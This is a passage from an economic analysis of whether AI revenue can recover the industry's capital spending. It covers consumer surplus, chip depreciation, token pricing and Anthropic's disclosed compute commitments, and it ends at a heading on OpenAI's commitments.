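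Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor, found that such averages hide wide variation. Its *The State of AI 2025* compared ten startups whose sales had soared with ten that had grown fast but more steadily. The first group had gross margins of about 25% and the second about 60%. One likely reason is that a product sold near or below cost attracts customers quickly, as Cursor's cheap plans did. Very rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that an application company has pricing power, and may even be a sign that it is selling tokens at a loss. Bessemer chose successful companies for both groups, so the typical startup probably does worse.

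### ServiceNow and the companies that already had customers

Established software companies start with assets that Cursor had to build. ServiceNow's software handles requests inside large organizations, such as reports of a broken laptop or questions about parental leave. It already stores customers' records and their rules for which employees may approve what. The company sells AI features as Now Assist, and in January 2026 it announced agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not depend on one lab.

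On January 28, 2026, ServiceNow reported that customers had signed up for more than $600 million a year of Now Assist and that its subscription revenue had grown 21% in the last quarter of 2025. Its shares fell about 10% the next day.

The small size of the AI business explains part of this reaction. Subscriptions brought in about $12.9 billion in 2025, and Now Assist was equal to less than 5% of that. Investors were more concerned about the other 95%. Much business software is priced per user, and an AI agent that resolves requests by itself reduces how many employees need access.

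Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 support workers, and AI agents let it manage with 700. The software company loses $30,000 a month unless it can charge about $43 more for each remaining worker or bill separately for the agents' work. Its AI sales could rise quickly while its total revenue from that customer fell. ServiceNow's results showed no such fall, since its subscriptions were still growing by a fifth. Investors were also worried about its recent agreement to buy the security firm Armis for $7.75 billion. The drop in its shares shows that expectations had worsened, but it would take a few years of contract renewals to find out whether investors were right.

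### How much users gain

Consumer surplus is the gain that users keep, like the lawyer's $400 in the earlier example. It doesn't appear in any company's accounts or in GDP, so economists have to ask people about it.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimate what generative AI is worth to its American users. In online experiments, they asked adults to choose between keeping their access for a month and giving it up for a payment, and varied the amount. The payment at which people switch from refusing to accepting measures what access is worth to them, and it averaged $98 a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gives about $97 billion for 2024. The leading AI companies' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion that year.

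Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026. That is more than the whole industry's annual revenue outside China, which Exponential View counted as $110 billion. Consumers seem to be getting much more out of AI than they pay for it.

Such answers are uncertain. People tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very high answers can raise the average. Losing AI for a month would also bother some users less than losing it permanently, and others more, such as a student with exams that month.

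The experiments also measure how much money users would want in return for losing all generative AI at once. A user who wants $98 to give up every chatbot might give up ChatGPT for almost nothing if Gemini remained free. No lab could therefore collect the $98, even if that figure is accurate.

### Nordhaus's 2%

A large gain for users would be normal for a new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of innovation, using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits and prices, since profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the gains, and prices would fall relative to wages if competition passed them on. Prices mostly fell relative to wages.

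This share is low because innovators capture little of the gain at first and their extra profit then shrinks as rivals catch up. Nordhaus estimated the initial share at about 7% and the decline at around 20% a year. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever, and future money loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting. The benefit to society is worth $100 ÷ 0.10, or $1,000 today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23 today, which is 2.3% of the total.

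The 2% seems far too low for AI at present. At its October-quarter rate, Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year. If that were 2% of the gains from AI, those gains would be worth $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world economy. Even at the 7% that Nordhaus found for the early years, they would be worth $3.7 trillion.

Subtracting a normal return on investment, as Nordhaus did, would reduce Nvidia's profit only slightly because the company has so little capital of its own. The better explanation is that Nvidia's profit comes from companies buying chips in the expectation of future gains, and not yet from the gains of users. If Nordhaus's pattern holds for AI, either those gains will be enormous or the profits will shrink. But his estimate is an average across many industries and half a century, and some innovators, such as drug companies with strong patents, keep much more than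 2%.

### Firms that reorganize their work

Many AI users are businesses, which can turn a gain into profit. An old argument is that the largest gains go to firms that change how they work, since any firm can buy the technology. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, traced this in factories that adopted electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power around 1900, and the large rise in productivity came only in the 1920s. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work.

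Suppose a legal review takes 200 hours, costs a law firm $60,000 and sells for $70,000. The firm buys $3,000 of AI for it. If its lawyers work as before and save 20 hours, the firm saves $6,000 and gains $3,000 after paying for the AI. If it reorganizes the review to take 100 hours, it saves $30,000 and gains $27,000. The application company receives $3,000 in both cases, but the firm gains nine times as much in the second.

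The second firm keeps the $27,000 only until its competitors learn to reorganize the same way. If they then accept their old profit of $10,000 per review, the price falls to $43,000 and the client receives the whole saving. By then, reorganizing mostly helps a firm stay in business rather than earn extra profit.

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that most firms had gained little from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

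PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026) found a similar split among 4,454 chief executives. Only 12% said that AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% had seen neither benefit. Companies that had prepared for AI, for example by making their data and systems work together, were three times as likely to report a meaningful financial return. This fits the argument about reorganization, but PwC sells advice on how to prepare, and well-run companies may be better at both preparing and making money.

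Both surveys may now understate the gains. PwC collected its answers in the autumn of 2025, before the improvement in agents that SemiAnalysis dates to December. Menlo Ventures' estimate that business spending on AI more than quadrupled in 2026 suggests that many firms have since found uses worth paying for, or at least fear being left behind. Either motive would raise spending this year, but only spending on worthwhile uses is likely to continue once firms review their budgets carefully.

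## Working out whether the capital spending is recovered

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a model lab. The lab spends it all on rented computing, and the cloud company spends $8 billion of that on new chips. The cloud company and the chipmaker have now recorded $18 billion of sales, but no user has paid anything. Sales between AI businesses only move money along the chain, so even rapid growth in those sales doesn't show whether the data centers will earn back their cost.

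The money to recover the capital spending has to come from outside the AI supply chain. In the long run, it comes from final demand or from what companies save or earn by using AI themselves. Investors can cover a shortfall only while they expect those two sources to grow.

*Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) tries to separate outside money from money that circulates among the labs, clouds and chipmakers. Newton, an investor, estimates that users were paying for AI at a rate of $116–140 billion a year in mid-2026, and that about $2.3 trillion of outside capital will have gone into the industry from 2024 through 2026. By these estimates, a year of users' payments equals about 5.7% of the investment.

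For chips and data centers alone, Newton calculates a yield of 2.6%. He assumes that the labs pay 60% of their revenue, about $55 billion a year, to cloud companies, and divides that by $2.1 trillion. Equipment with an average life of seven years loses 14% of its cost each year, so a yield of 2.6% would fall far short of covering the loss. But the two figures cover different things. The $55 billion is almost entirely the labs' payments, while the $2.1 trillion also includes Amazon's warehouses, the servers behind Google Search and equipment that wasn't running yet.

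Gains from internal use are harder to count. If AI brings Meta more advertising, for example, the added revenue won't appear in a count of AI revenue. Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 but has no large cloud business, so it has to recover most of that through its own products. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta told investors its Muse AI takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

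### Cahn's formula

The best-known attempt to work out how much users must pay came from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. In September 2023, Cahn, in *AI's $200B Question*, started with Nvidia's sales and doubled them twice:

revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly chip sales × 2 × 2

Cahn started with the $50 billion of chips a year that Nvidia was on course to sell. He doubled that to cover the other costs of a data center, which he described as energy, and doubled it again to give the business using the chips a 50% margin. By this estimate, each year's chips would have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime.

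Cahn then made generous guesses about AI revenue, such as $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and still found a shortfall of at least $125 billion. By June 2024 the same formula gave $600 billion, and Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* put the shortfall at $500 billion.

These holes come from comparing the revenue that data centers must earn over their lifetime with the revenue the industry earns in one year. Suppose the industry buys $100 billion of data centers every year, each lasts five years, and each year's purchases must bring in $200 billion over their life, or $40 billion a year. The industry needs $40 billion of revenue in the first year, $80 billion in the second, and $200 billion only from the fifth year on, when five years' worth of data centers are running. Cahn's comparison is right for an industry that has been spending steadily for years, but it overstated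 the hole for one that had just started.

In other respects, the formula was too lenient. It included no profit for the cloud companies, as Cahn acknowledged, and it counted a dollar of revenue five years away as worth a dollar today.

Some of Cahn's forecasts now look wrong too. In June 2024 he thought the chip shortage was almost over, that rented computing was becoming a commodity, and that buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. He looked right when H100 rental prices slumped in mid-2025, but they have since recovered and the cloud companies have run short of capacity again. The revenue also arrived faster than he expected, much of it at Anthropic, which his early articles didn't mention.

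Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, accepts that AI coding has made the route to repayment clearer. But spending has also grown, so a single year's data centers now need $1.5 trillion of lifetime revenue, and everything built since the launch of ChatGPT needs about $3 trillion. Spread over six years, $3 trillion is $500 billion a year, nearly three times the industry's June run-rate of $175 billion. Fernholz, in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, misreports the $1.5 trillion as the industry's infrastructure spending in 2026, which is actually about half that.

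Nvidia's latest forecast is for $130 billion in revenue in the 14 weeks to January 2027, or about $480 billion a year. That raises the formula's answer to $1.9 trillion, or somewhat less if Nvidia's sales outside data centers are excluded. Cahn expects the formula to underestimate more and more, because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips and assumes that memory and construction still cost no more than the Nvidia chips.

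### The yearly payment that recovers an investment

A better calculation treats the equipment like a loan that its owner repays in equal yearly amounts. If the equipment costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a return of r, the payment is:

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For a $100 chip that lasts four years and has to earn 10% a year, the formula gives an annual payment of $31.55. In the first year, $10 of that is the return on the $100, and the other $21.55 repays part of the purchase price. The second year's return is 10% of the remaining $78.45, so more of the payment goes toward the purchase price. The fourth payment brings the balance to zero.

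Business Engineer's account of Exponential View's June report puts 2026 capital spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds at $848 billion and attributes $535 billion of it to AI. The table shows what it takes to recover the $535 billion with a 10% return. The last column assumes that electricity, staff, marketing and other running costs take half of revenue, leaving a 50% margin before depreciation.

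| How long the equipment lasts | Yearly payment | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $169 billion | $338 billion |
| 6 years | $123 billion | $246 billion |
| 8 years | $100 billion | $201 billion |

This is for one year's purchases. The industry also has to recover what it spent before 2026 and whatever it spends next.

The $535 billion is an estimate of spending above the trend from before the AI boom, which reaches $313 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find that the five biggest spenders spent only $155 billion in 2022 and slightly less in 2023. If ordinary spending had stayed at $155 billion, AI's part of the 2026 total would be $693 billion, and every amount in the table would be 30% higher.

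Buildings lower the annual payment because they last longer than chips. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. If the $535 billion splits the same way, and the buildings last 14 years as Exponential View assumes, the annual payment falls from $123 billion to $105 billion with six-year chips, and is $135 billion with four-year chips.

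Equal payments are also a little unrealistic, since a new chip usually earns more than an old one. If all the equipment lasts six years but its earnings fall by 20% a year, it has to earn $188 billion in the first year and only $62 billion in the last. An owner who does well at first may therefore just be collecting the money needed to make up for the later years. If the equipment sits idle for a year before it starts earning, the equal six-year payment rises from $123 billion to $135 billion.

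### Why covering depreciation is not enough

Exponential View's test is easier to pass, requiring revenue to be twice depreciation. According to Business Engineer, the industry's AI equipment will depreciate by about $111 billion in 2026, after roughly $1 trillion of cumulative spending, so passing would take revenue of about $223 billion a year.

Quarterly revenue passed quarterly depreciation for the first time at the end of 2025. That is progress, and it rules out the more extreme claim that hardly anyone is paying for AI. But some of this revenue was investors' money that labs spent on training.

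An owner who only covers depreciation recovers the purchase price but earns no return. The $100 chip that lasts four years depreciates by $25 a year. Four annual payments of $25 add up to $100, but at a 10% discount rate they are worth only $79 on the day of purchase, so the owner would have done better to invest the money elsewhere. Revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, so it must exceed $25 a year just to recover the purchase price.

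According to Wachter and Wachter, an investment is worthwhile only if the equipment earns its depreciation plus the required return on the money still tied up in it. For the $535 billion, with a six-year life and a 10% return, that is $89 billion of depreciation and $54 billion of return in the first year. The $54 billion shrinks in later years as the equipment wears out.

The $223 billion target leaves some room for other costs, but perhaps not enough for a return. If running costs take half of that revenue, depreciation takes the other half, and nothing is left for lenders and shareholders. To earn 10% on $1 trillion of equipment, assuming Alphabet's split between servers and buildings, the owners need $197 billion a year after running costs. That requires revenue of $394 billion if running costs take half of it, and still $262 billion if they take only a quarter.

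Exponential View's depreciation figure will also rise even without further spending, because some of the $1 trillion of equipment will run for only part of 2026. Over a full year, depreciation on the same equipment would be about $133 billion.

### How much the industry is spending

Forecasts of capital spending differ mainly in which companies they include.

| Whose spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
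|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (Fitzgerald) | – | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Those four and Oracle (Wachter and Wachter) | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Hyperscalers and neoclouds (Business Engineer) | $459 billion | $848 billion | – |
| Five American and four Chinese companies (Telecompaper) | About $465 billion | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

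The last row is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. None of these totals measures AI spending exactly. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that the usual figure for American hyperscalers includes some non-AI spending and leaves out private companies and most of Asia.

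The four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months dropped from $209 billion to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. They are therefore close to the point where their other businesses cannot pay for the whole build-out, and further growth will depend more on lenders and shareholders.

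Shareholders have become harder to please. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Slower growth in search was part of the reason.

Analysts expect spending to stop doubling. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the consensus forecast staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Perhaps $800 billion a year of that would go to AI and the rest to ordinary spending. The table adds the AI spending to the $1 trillion already spent and applies the same assumptions as before: a 10% return, six-year servers, 14-year buildings and a 50% margin. The last column starts from the June 2026 run-rate of $175 billion.

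| By the end of | Total AI investment | Yearly revenue needed | Growth needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $394 billion | 50% |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | $708 billion | 26% |
| 2030 | $4.2 trillion | $1.65 trillion | 13% |

The 2030 row is slightly too high because the oldest chips will have worn out by then. The required revenue is large, but the outlook for the industry is more encouraging than its size implies because AI revenue is growing quickly. It grew by about 35% a quarter in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI grew faster in the third quarter. If AI revenue kept growing at 35% a quarter, it would still be too low at the end of 2026 but would pass the required level during 2027.

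Revenue would then have to grow by about 33% a year until 2030, starting from the already very large level required at the end of 2027. Epoch AI thinks that if Anthropic and OpenAI together pass $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the technology stops improving then. That would still be well short of the $1.65 trillion required. Recovering the planned spending probably requires better models as well as more customers for the current ones.

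Goldman Sachs seems to have given two very different answers to how much big tech companies must earn to justify their capital spending. Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the five largest American hyperscalers need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even on their spending. In January, according to Fortune (2026), Goldman had said that big tech companies would need more than $1 trillion a year in profit, over twice the $450 billion that analysts expected them to make in 2026.

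The $300 billion is the amount needed to avoid a loss. By the method used here, breaking even would take about $267 billion for the equipment in place at the end of 2026 and $480 billion for the equipment in place at the end of 2027. The $1 trillion is the amount the companies would have to earn from AI, advertising and everything else they sell to keep the high returns their investors are used to. It is also based on average capital spending of $500 billion a year from 2025 through 2027, while Vanguard's figures now average more than $760 billion.

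Forecasts of spending are poor evidence that users will pay. One Goldman Sachs model projects that yearly AI investment will grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The projection is based on analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales and the number of data centers those chips would need, not on how much people will use AI. Wachter and Wachter infer AI's future productivity from the spending itself, calculating that the investment expected through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. Companies must expect a rise of that size if they are investing rationally, but they may not be, since companies have built too much before.

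### How long chips last

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused cloud companies of hiding part of their costs by assuming that chips last longer than they do. Nvidia brings out new products every two or three years, yet the companies had lengthened the life they assume for their equipment. The Albany Advertiser quotes Burry calling this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that it would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

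Suppose a company spends $90 billion on servers every year. The table shows its depreciation if it assumes the servers last six years or three.

| Year | Six-year life | Three-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | $45 billion | $90 billion | $45 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $90 billion | $30 billion |
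| 5 | $75 billion | $90 billion | $15 billion |
| 6 | $90 billion | $90 billion | – |

Over the first three years, the longer life raises reported profit by $90 billion. The yearly difference disappears by the sixth year if spending stays level, but persists if spending keeps growing. The higher profits are accurate if the servers last six years, but if they last only three, the company will have to write off servers that are still on its books at half their cost.

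The effect on any one company depends heavily on the assumptions. The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* reports Burry's estimates that by 2028 earnings will be overstated by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* reports another of his estimates, that Oracle's earnings could be overstated by as much as 62%.

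The companies' depreciation policies are public, so "fraud" is a strange word for them. *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) gives the usual depreciation period as five to six years. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of its AI servers to five years, while Microsoft lengthened that of its data center buildings from 15 years to 25. These changes cover different assets, although Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) describes them as opposite assumptions about the same one. Microsoft's change raises its reported profit but is not evidence of how long chips last.

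Evidence from older chips mostly goes against Burry. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in February 2026 that the company had not retired its six-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips, because customers still wanted them. Azhar told Bloomberg News that the H100 was fully in demand in its fourth year.

An early H100 may already have paid for itself. The chip in the earlier example costs $36,000, is rented 90% of the time and costs $5,000 a year to run. This calculation assumes that it rented for $3.05 an hour in its first year, $2.40 in the second, $1.70 in the third and $2.40 in the fourth. The second-year rent is a guess, and the others are market rates from different points in the chip's life. Discounted at 10% a year, the first three years of earnings after running costs were worth about $35,100 at the time of purchase, slightly less than the chip's price. The fourth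 year brings the total to $44,600. The owner would have earned close to 10% a year even if the chip had lasted only three years, as Burry assumed.

Exponential View's evidence from the T4, an eight-year-old Nvidia chip, is harder to interpret. Business Engineer reports that T4s still earn a gross rental yield of 42%, but a yield depends on the price used to calculate it. For example, a chip that rents for $420 a year yields 42% on a second-hand price of $1,000 but only 14% on an original price of $3,000. A 42% yield on the second-hand price would show that somebody made a good purchase recently, but only the yield on the original price would help show whether the original buyer recovered the cost.

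All these chips have also been aging during a shortage. A chip's useful life ends when its owner has a better use for the space and electricity, which can happen long before it breaks. Suppose the old chips in one megawatt of a data center bring in $8 million a year after running costs, while new chips would cost $45 million and bring in $20 million a year. Spread over six years at 10%, the $45 million comes to $10.3 million a year, which leaves $9.7 million. That is more than the old chips bring in, so the owner should replace them even though they still make money. Companies that can't get enough new chips keep the old ones running, but if chips become plentiful while electricity stays scarce, replacement could come much sooner.

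The result of the depreciation test depends heavily on how long chips are assumed to last. According to Business Engineer, hosting revenue in early 2026 exceeded depreciation by 19% if chips last six years and by 36% if they last eight. Those percentages imply that chips account for about half of the depreciation, and that revenue would only just have covered depreciation if chips lasted a little over four years. If they lasted three years, depreciation would have been about $31 billion, against revenue of $25 billion.

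Five or six years seems a reasonable estimate for chips bought up to about 2023. For the far larger number bought in 2026, the evidence won't exist until around 2030, and by then the industry will have spent several trillion dollars more.

### Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money

Business Engineer reports that a 10% cut in the price of tokens leads customers to use 12–18% more of them. If this is true, falling prices help the industry pay for its data centers, because the extra use more than makes up for the lower price. But a 10% cut would raise revenue by only about 1–6% (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.062).

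Profit can still fall. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 and pays $50 for the computing that serves its customers.

| After a 10% price cut | Use rises 12% | Use rises 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100.80 | $106.20 |
| Profit if each token costs the same to produce | $44.80 | $47.20 |
| Profit if each token costs 10% less to produce | $50.40 | $53.10 |

If its costs stayed the same, the company would need 25% more use just to keep its profit at $50. A price cut this large helps repay the data centers only if computing also gets cheaper, as it has been.

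Small revenue gains from each price cut add up over many cuts. Business Engineer puts the fall in the average price of a million tokens at about $17 to $2 over 18 months, equal to about 20 successive cuts of 10%. If revenue responded to each cut as reported, the cuts would have raised it by between 17% and 230%. At the growth rate of 35% a quarter, the industry's revenue rose by about 500% in 18 months, so cheaper tokens alone can't explain the growth, even at the top of the range.

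The range is probably too high, because it is very hard to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models. Suppose the price of tokens halves while a better model comes out, and use triples. Revenue rises by 50%, and an analyst might credit the price cut. But if the better model would have doubled use at the old price, the price cut multiplied use by only 1.5 and would have reduced revenue by 25% by itself.

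The mistake is easy to make with Google's numbers. Business Engineer supports its estimate by comparing a 50-fold rise in the tokens Google processes each month with a 97% fall in price. Wing notes that Google's count includes free services such as the AI summaries in its search results. Users of a free service can't respond to a price cut, although cheaper computing may have encouraged Google to offer them more. Wing compares prices with several measures of demand for the whole industry, and warns that they show only the direction of the response, not its size.

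AI agents also increase token use regardless of price. Business Engineer puts a typical conversation about code at 3,390 tokens and a coding task done by an agent at about 4.2 million. A programmer who switches from one to the other because agents have become good enough will buy over a thousand times as many tokens per task, and some of that increase will be wrongly attributed to falling token prices.

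Anthropic's growth in early 2026 has the same problem. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, just as it released Opus 4.5. Epoch AI thinks that model may have been good enough at coding to set off the boom in agents. Anthropic's revenue run-rate more than tripled in the following quarter. If demand responded to price as reported, the cut would have raised revenue by between 9% and 87%, so most of the growth must have come from something else, most likely the better model.

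OpenAI's prices support this. Wing reports that the price of OpenAI's leading model fell from $30 per million tokens with GPT-4 to $1.25 with GPT-5, then rose to about $5 with GPT-5.5, and the company's revenue kept growing. Wing also cites a Menlo Ventures survey in which businesses moved 66% of their AI work to the newest model within months, while only 11% changed suppliers to save money.

OpenAI's growth after its price cuts in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a lab that cuts its price can take customers from other labs without increasing the industry's total revenue. Recovering the capital spending depends on how much more all customers spend when all prices fall, and no published estimate isolates that well.

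How safe the investment is depends partly on which of the two causes drives growth. Price cuts can continue as long as chips and software keep getting more efficient. Growth from better models depends on further research, which is expensive for the labs and may not succeed on schedule.

Revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity reflects both price and use. Business Engineer puts it at more than $7 billion a year. Nishball and colleagues found a total cost of about $38 per watt for Nvidia's newest systems, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Recovering that with a 10% return requires about $7.5 billion a year after running costs, or about $15 billion of revenue at a 50% margin. New data centers therefore need roughly twice as much revenue per gigawatt as the average one brings in now. If they produce ten times as many tokens with the same electricity, and customers buy them all, the average price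 per token can fall by almost 80% and revenue will still be $15 billion. If the price falls by 90%, revenue will be only $7 billion.

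## Contracts, supplier finance and the risk of a fall in demand

If users pay less than the data centers need to earn, the contracts between AI companies show who takes the loss. That depends on who must pay, for how long, and with whose money.

Suppose a cloud company borrows $8 billion and adds $2 billion of its own to buy chips for a lab, which promises to rent them for $3 billion a year for five years. After two years, most of the lab's customers leave. Under a take-or-pay contract, which requires the buyer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, the lab still owes $9 billion, and its shareholders lose first. If the lab has only $4 billion left, the cloud company can collect at most that much and must rent the chips to someone else at whatever price it can get. If that doesn't cover the loan, the lenders lose too. But if the contract let the lab leave on 90 days' notice,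 the lab would owe only $750 million, and the cloud company would take most of the loss immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the computing now under contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion by Anthropic. Anthropic's terms are better known because it described them in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

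### Reconciling Anthropic's totals

Within about two weeks of the first filing, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $475 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing. Of that, $389.9 billion is with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Smaller providers include Nscale and Lambda. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists about $161 billion more for five-year leases of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic rents through Broadcom. Together these come to about $636 billion, close to the $630 billion that Tully gives for seven service contracts and equipment leases.

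Kahn gives a total of up to $750 billion with chip leases, and Parekh gives about $800 billion. These totals probably include more computing on Google's chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects this computing to cost $125–150 billion but leaves it out of its table of commitments because the price depends on what the suppliers deliver. Adding that cost to the $636 billion gives $761–786 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total that matches none of these.

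According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing includes leases that haven't started and agreements signed after September, but excludes $150–175 billion of computing without a fixed price. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, and AIStockWire attributes $451.2 billion of that to leases that hadn't started.

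| Published total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud contracts |
| About $630 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| $750–800 billion | Probably also computing for 2028–2031 without a fixed price |
| $895 billion | Purchases and leases with fixed amounts, including leases that haven't started |
| $901 billion | The same, eight days later |

The increase from $750 billion to $895 billion therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic signed $145 billion of new contracts in a week.

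### What Anthropic can cancel

Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. AIStockWire gets $441.7 billion from the November filing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, breaks down the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The remaining $165 billion or so is presumably mostly the Broadcom leases, which are close to that size.

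| Cloud supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

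If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts' terms.

The SpaceXAI contracts look similar in size but put most of the risk on the supplier. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which it expects in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can leave end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, the contracts would end by the end of June, and it would have paid at most about $22 billion from December onward. SpaceX would then have to find other customers for the chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculates that a year of Anthropic's payments equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. The same measure is 1.5% for Amazon, 4.1% for Alphabet and about 2,300%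 for Nscale, which might not survive losing Anthropic.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion comes from arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that suppliers may still need financing, a site or official approval. If a supplier doesn't get what it needs, Anthropic may owe nothing, but it also gets no computing capacity.

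Anthropic has much less room to cut spending soon, because only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion it owes in the twelve months after September 2026 comes from arrangements of this kind.

Anthropic is also starting to take on risk that cloud companies usually carry. Tully reports that the company plans in some cases to buy chips and install them in data centers that other companies operate. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. If demand fell, Anthropic would be left with unwanted chips as well as rent to pay.

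### What Anthropic's customers have promised

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future purchases, less than three months of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Even if all $10.8 billion arrived within a year, it would cover 15% of the $69.8 billion due.

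Anthropic is trying to reduce this mismatch by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign non-cancelable contracts for several years. This makes its revenue safer but passes some of the risk to the customer. A bank that promises to spend $10 million a year on Claude would have to keep paying even if it found a better model.

At first, Anthropic could pay from its savings. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in November. Together, these would cover about three years of payments at $69.8 billion a year. But about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, so payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic would need annual revenue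 of $232 billion to keep computing at half of revenue, its share in the second quarter. That is nearly three times its October run-rate of $81 billion, though revenue would reach that level in less than a year if it kept growing at the third-quarter rate.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If its forecasts are sound, growth will be higher than that about nine times out of ten. Outsiders can't check the forecast, and Anthropic has grown so quickly that it has little experience of slow growth to base it on.

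### What is known about OpenAI's commitments

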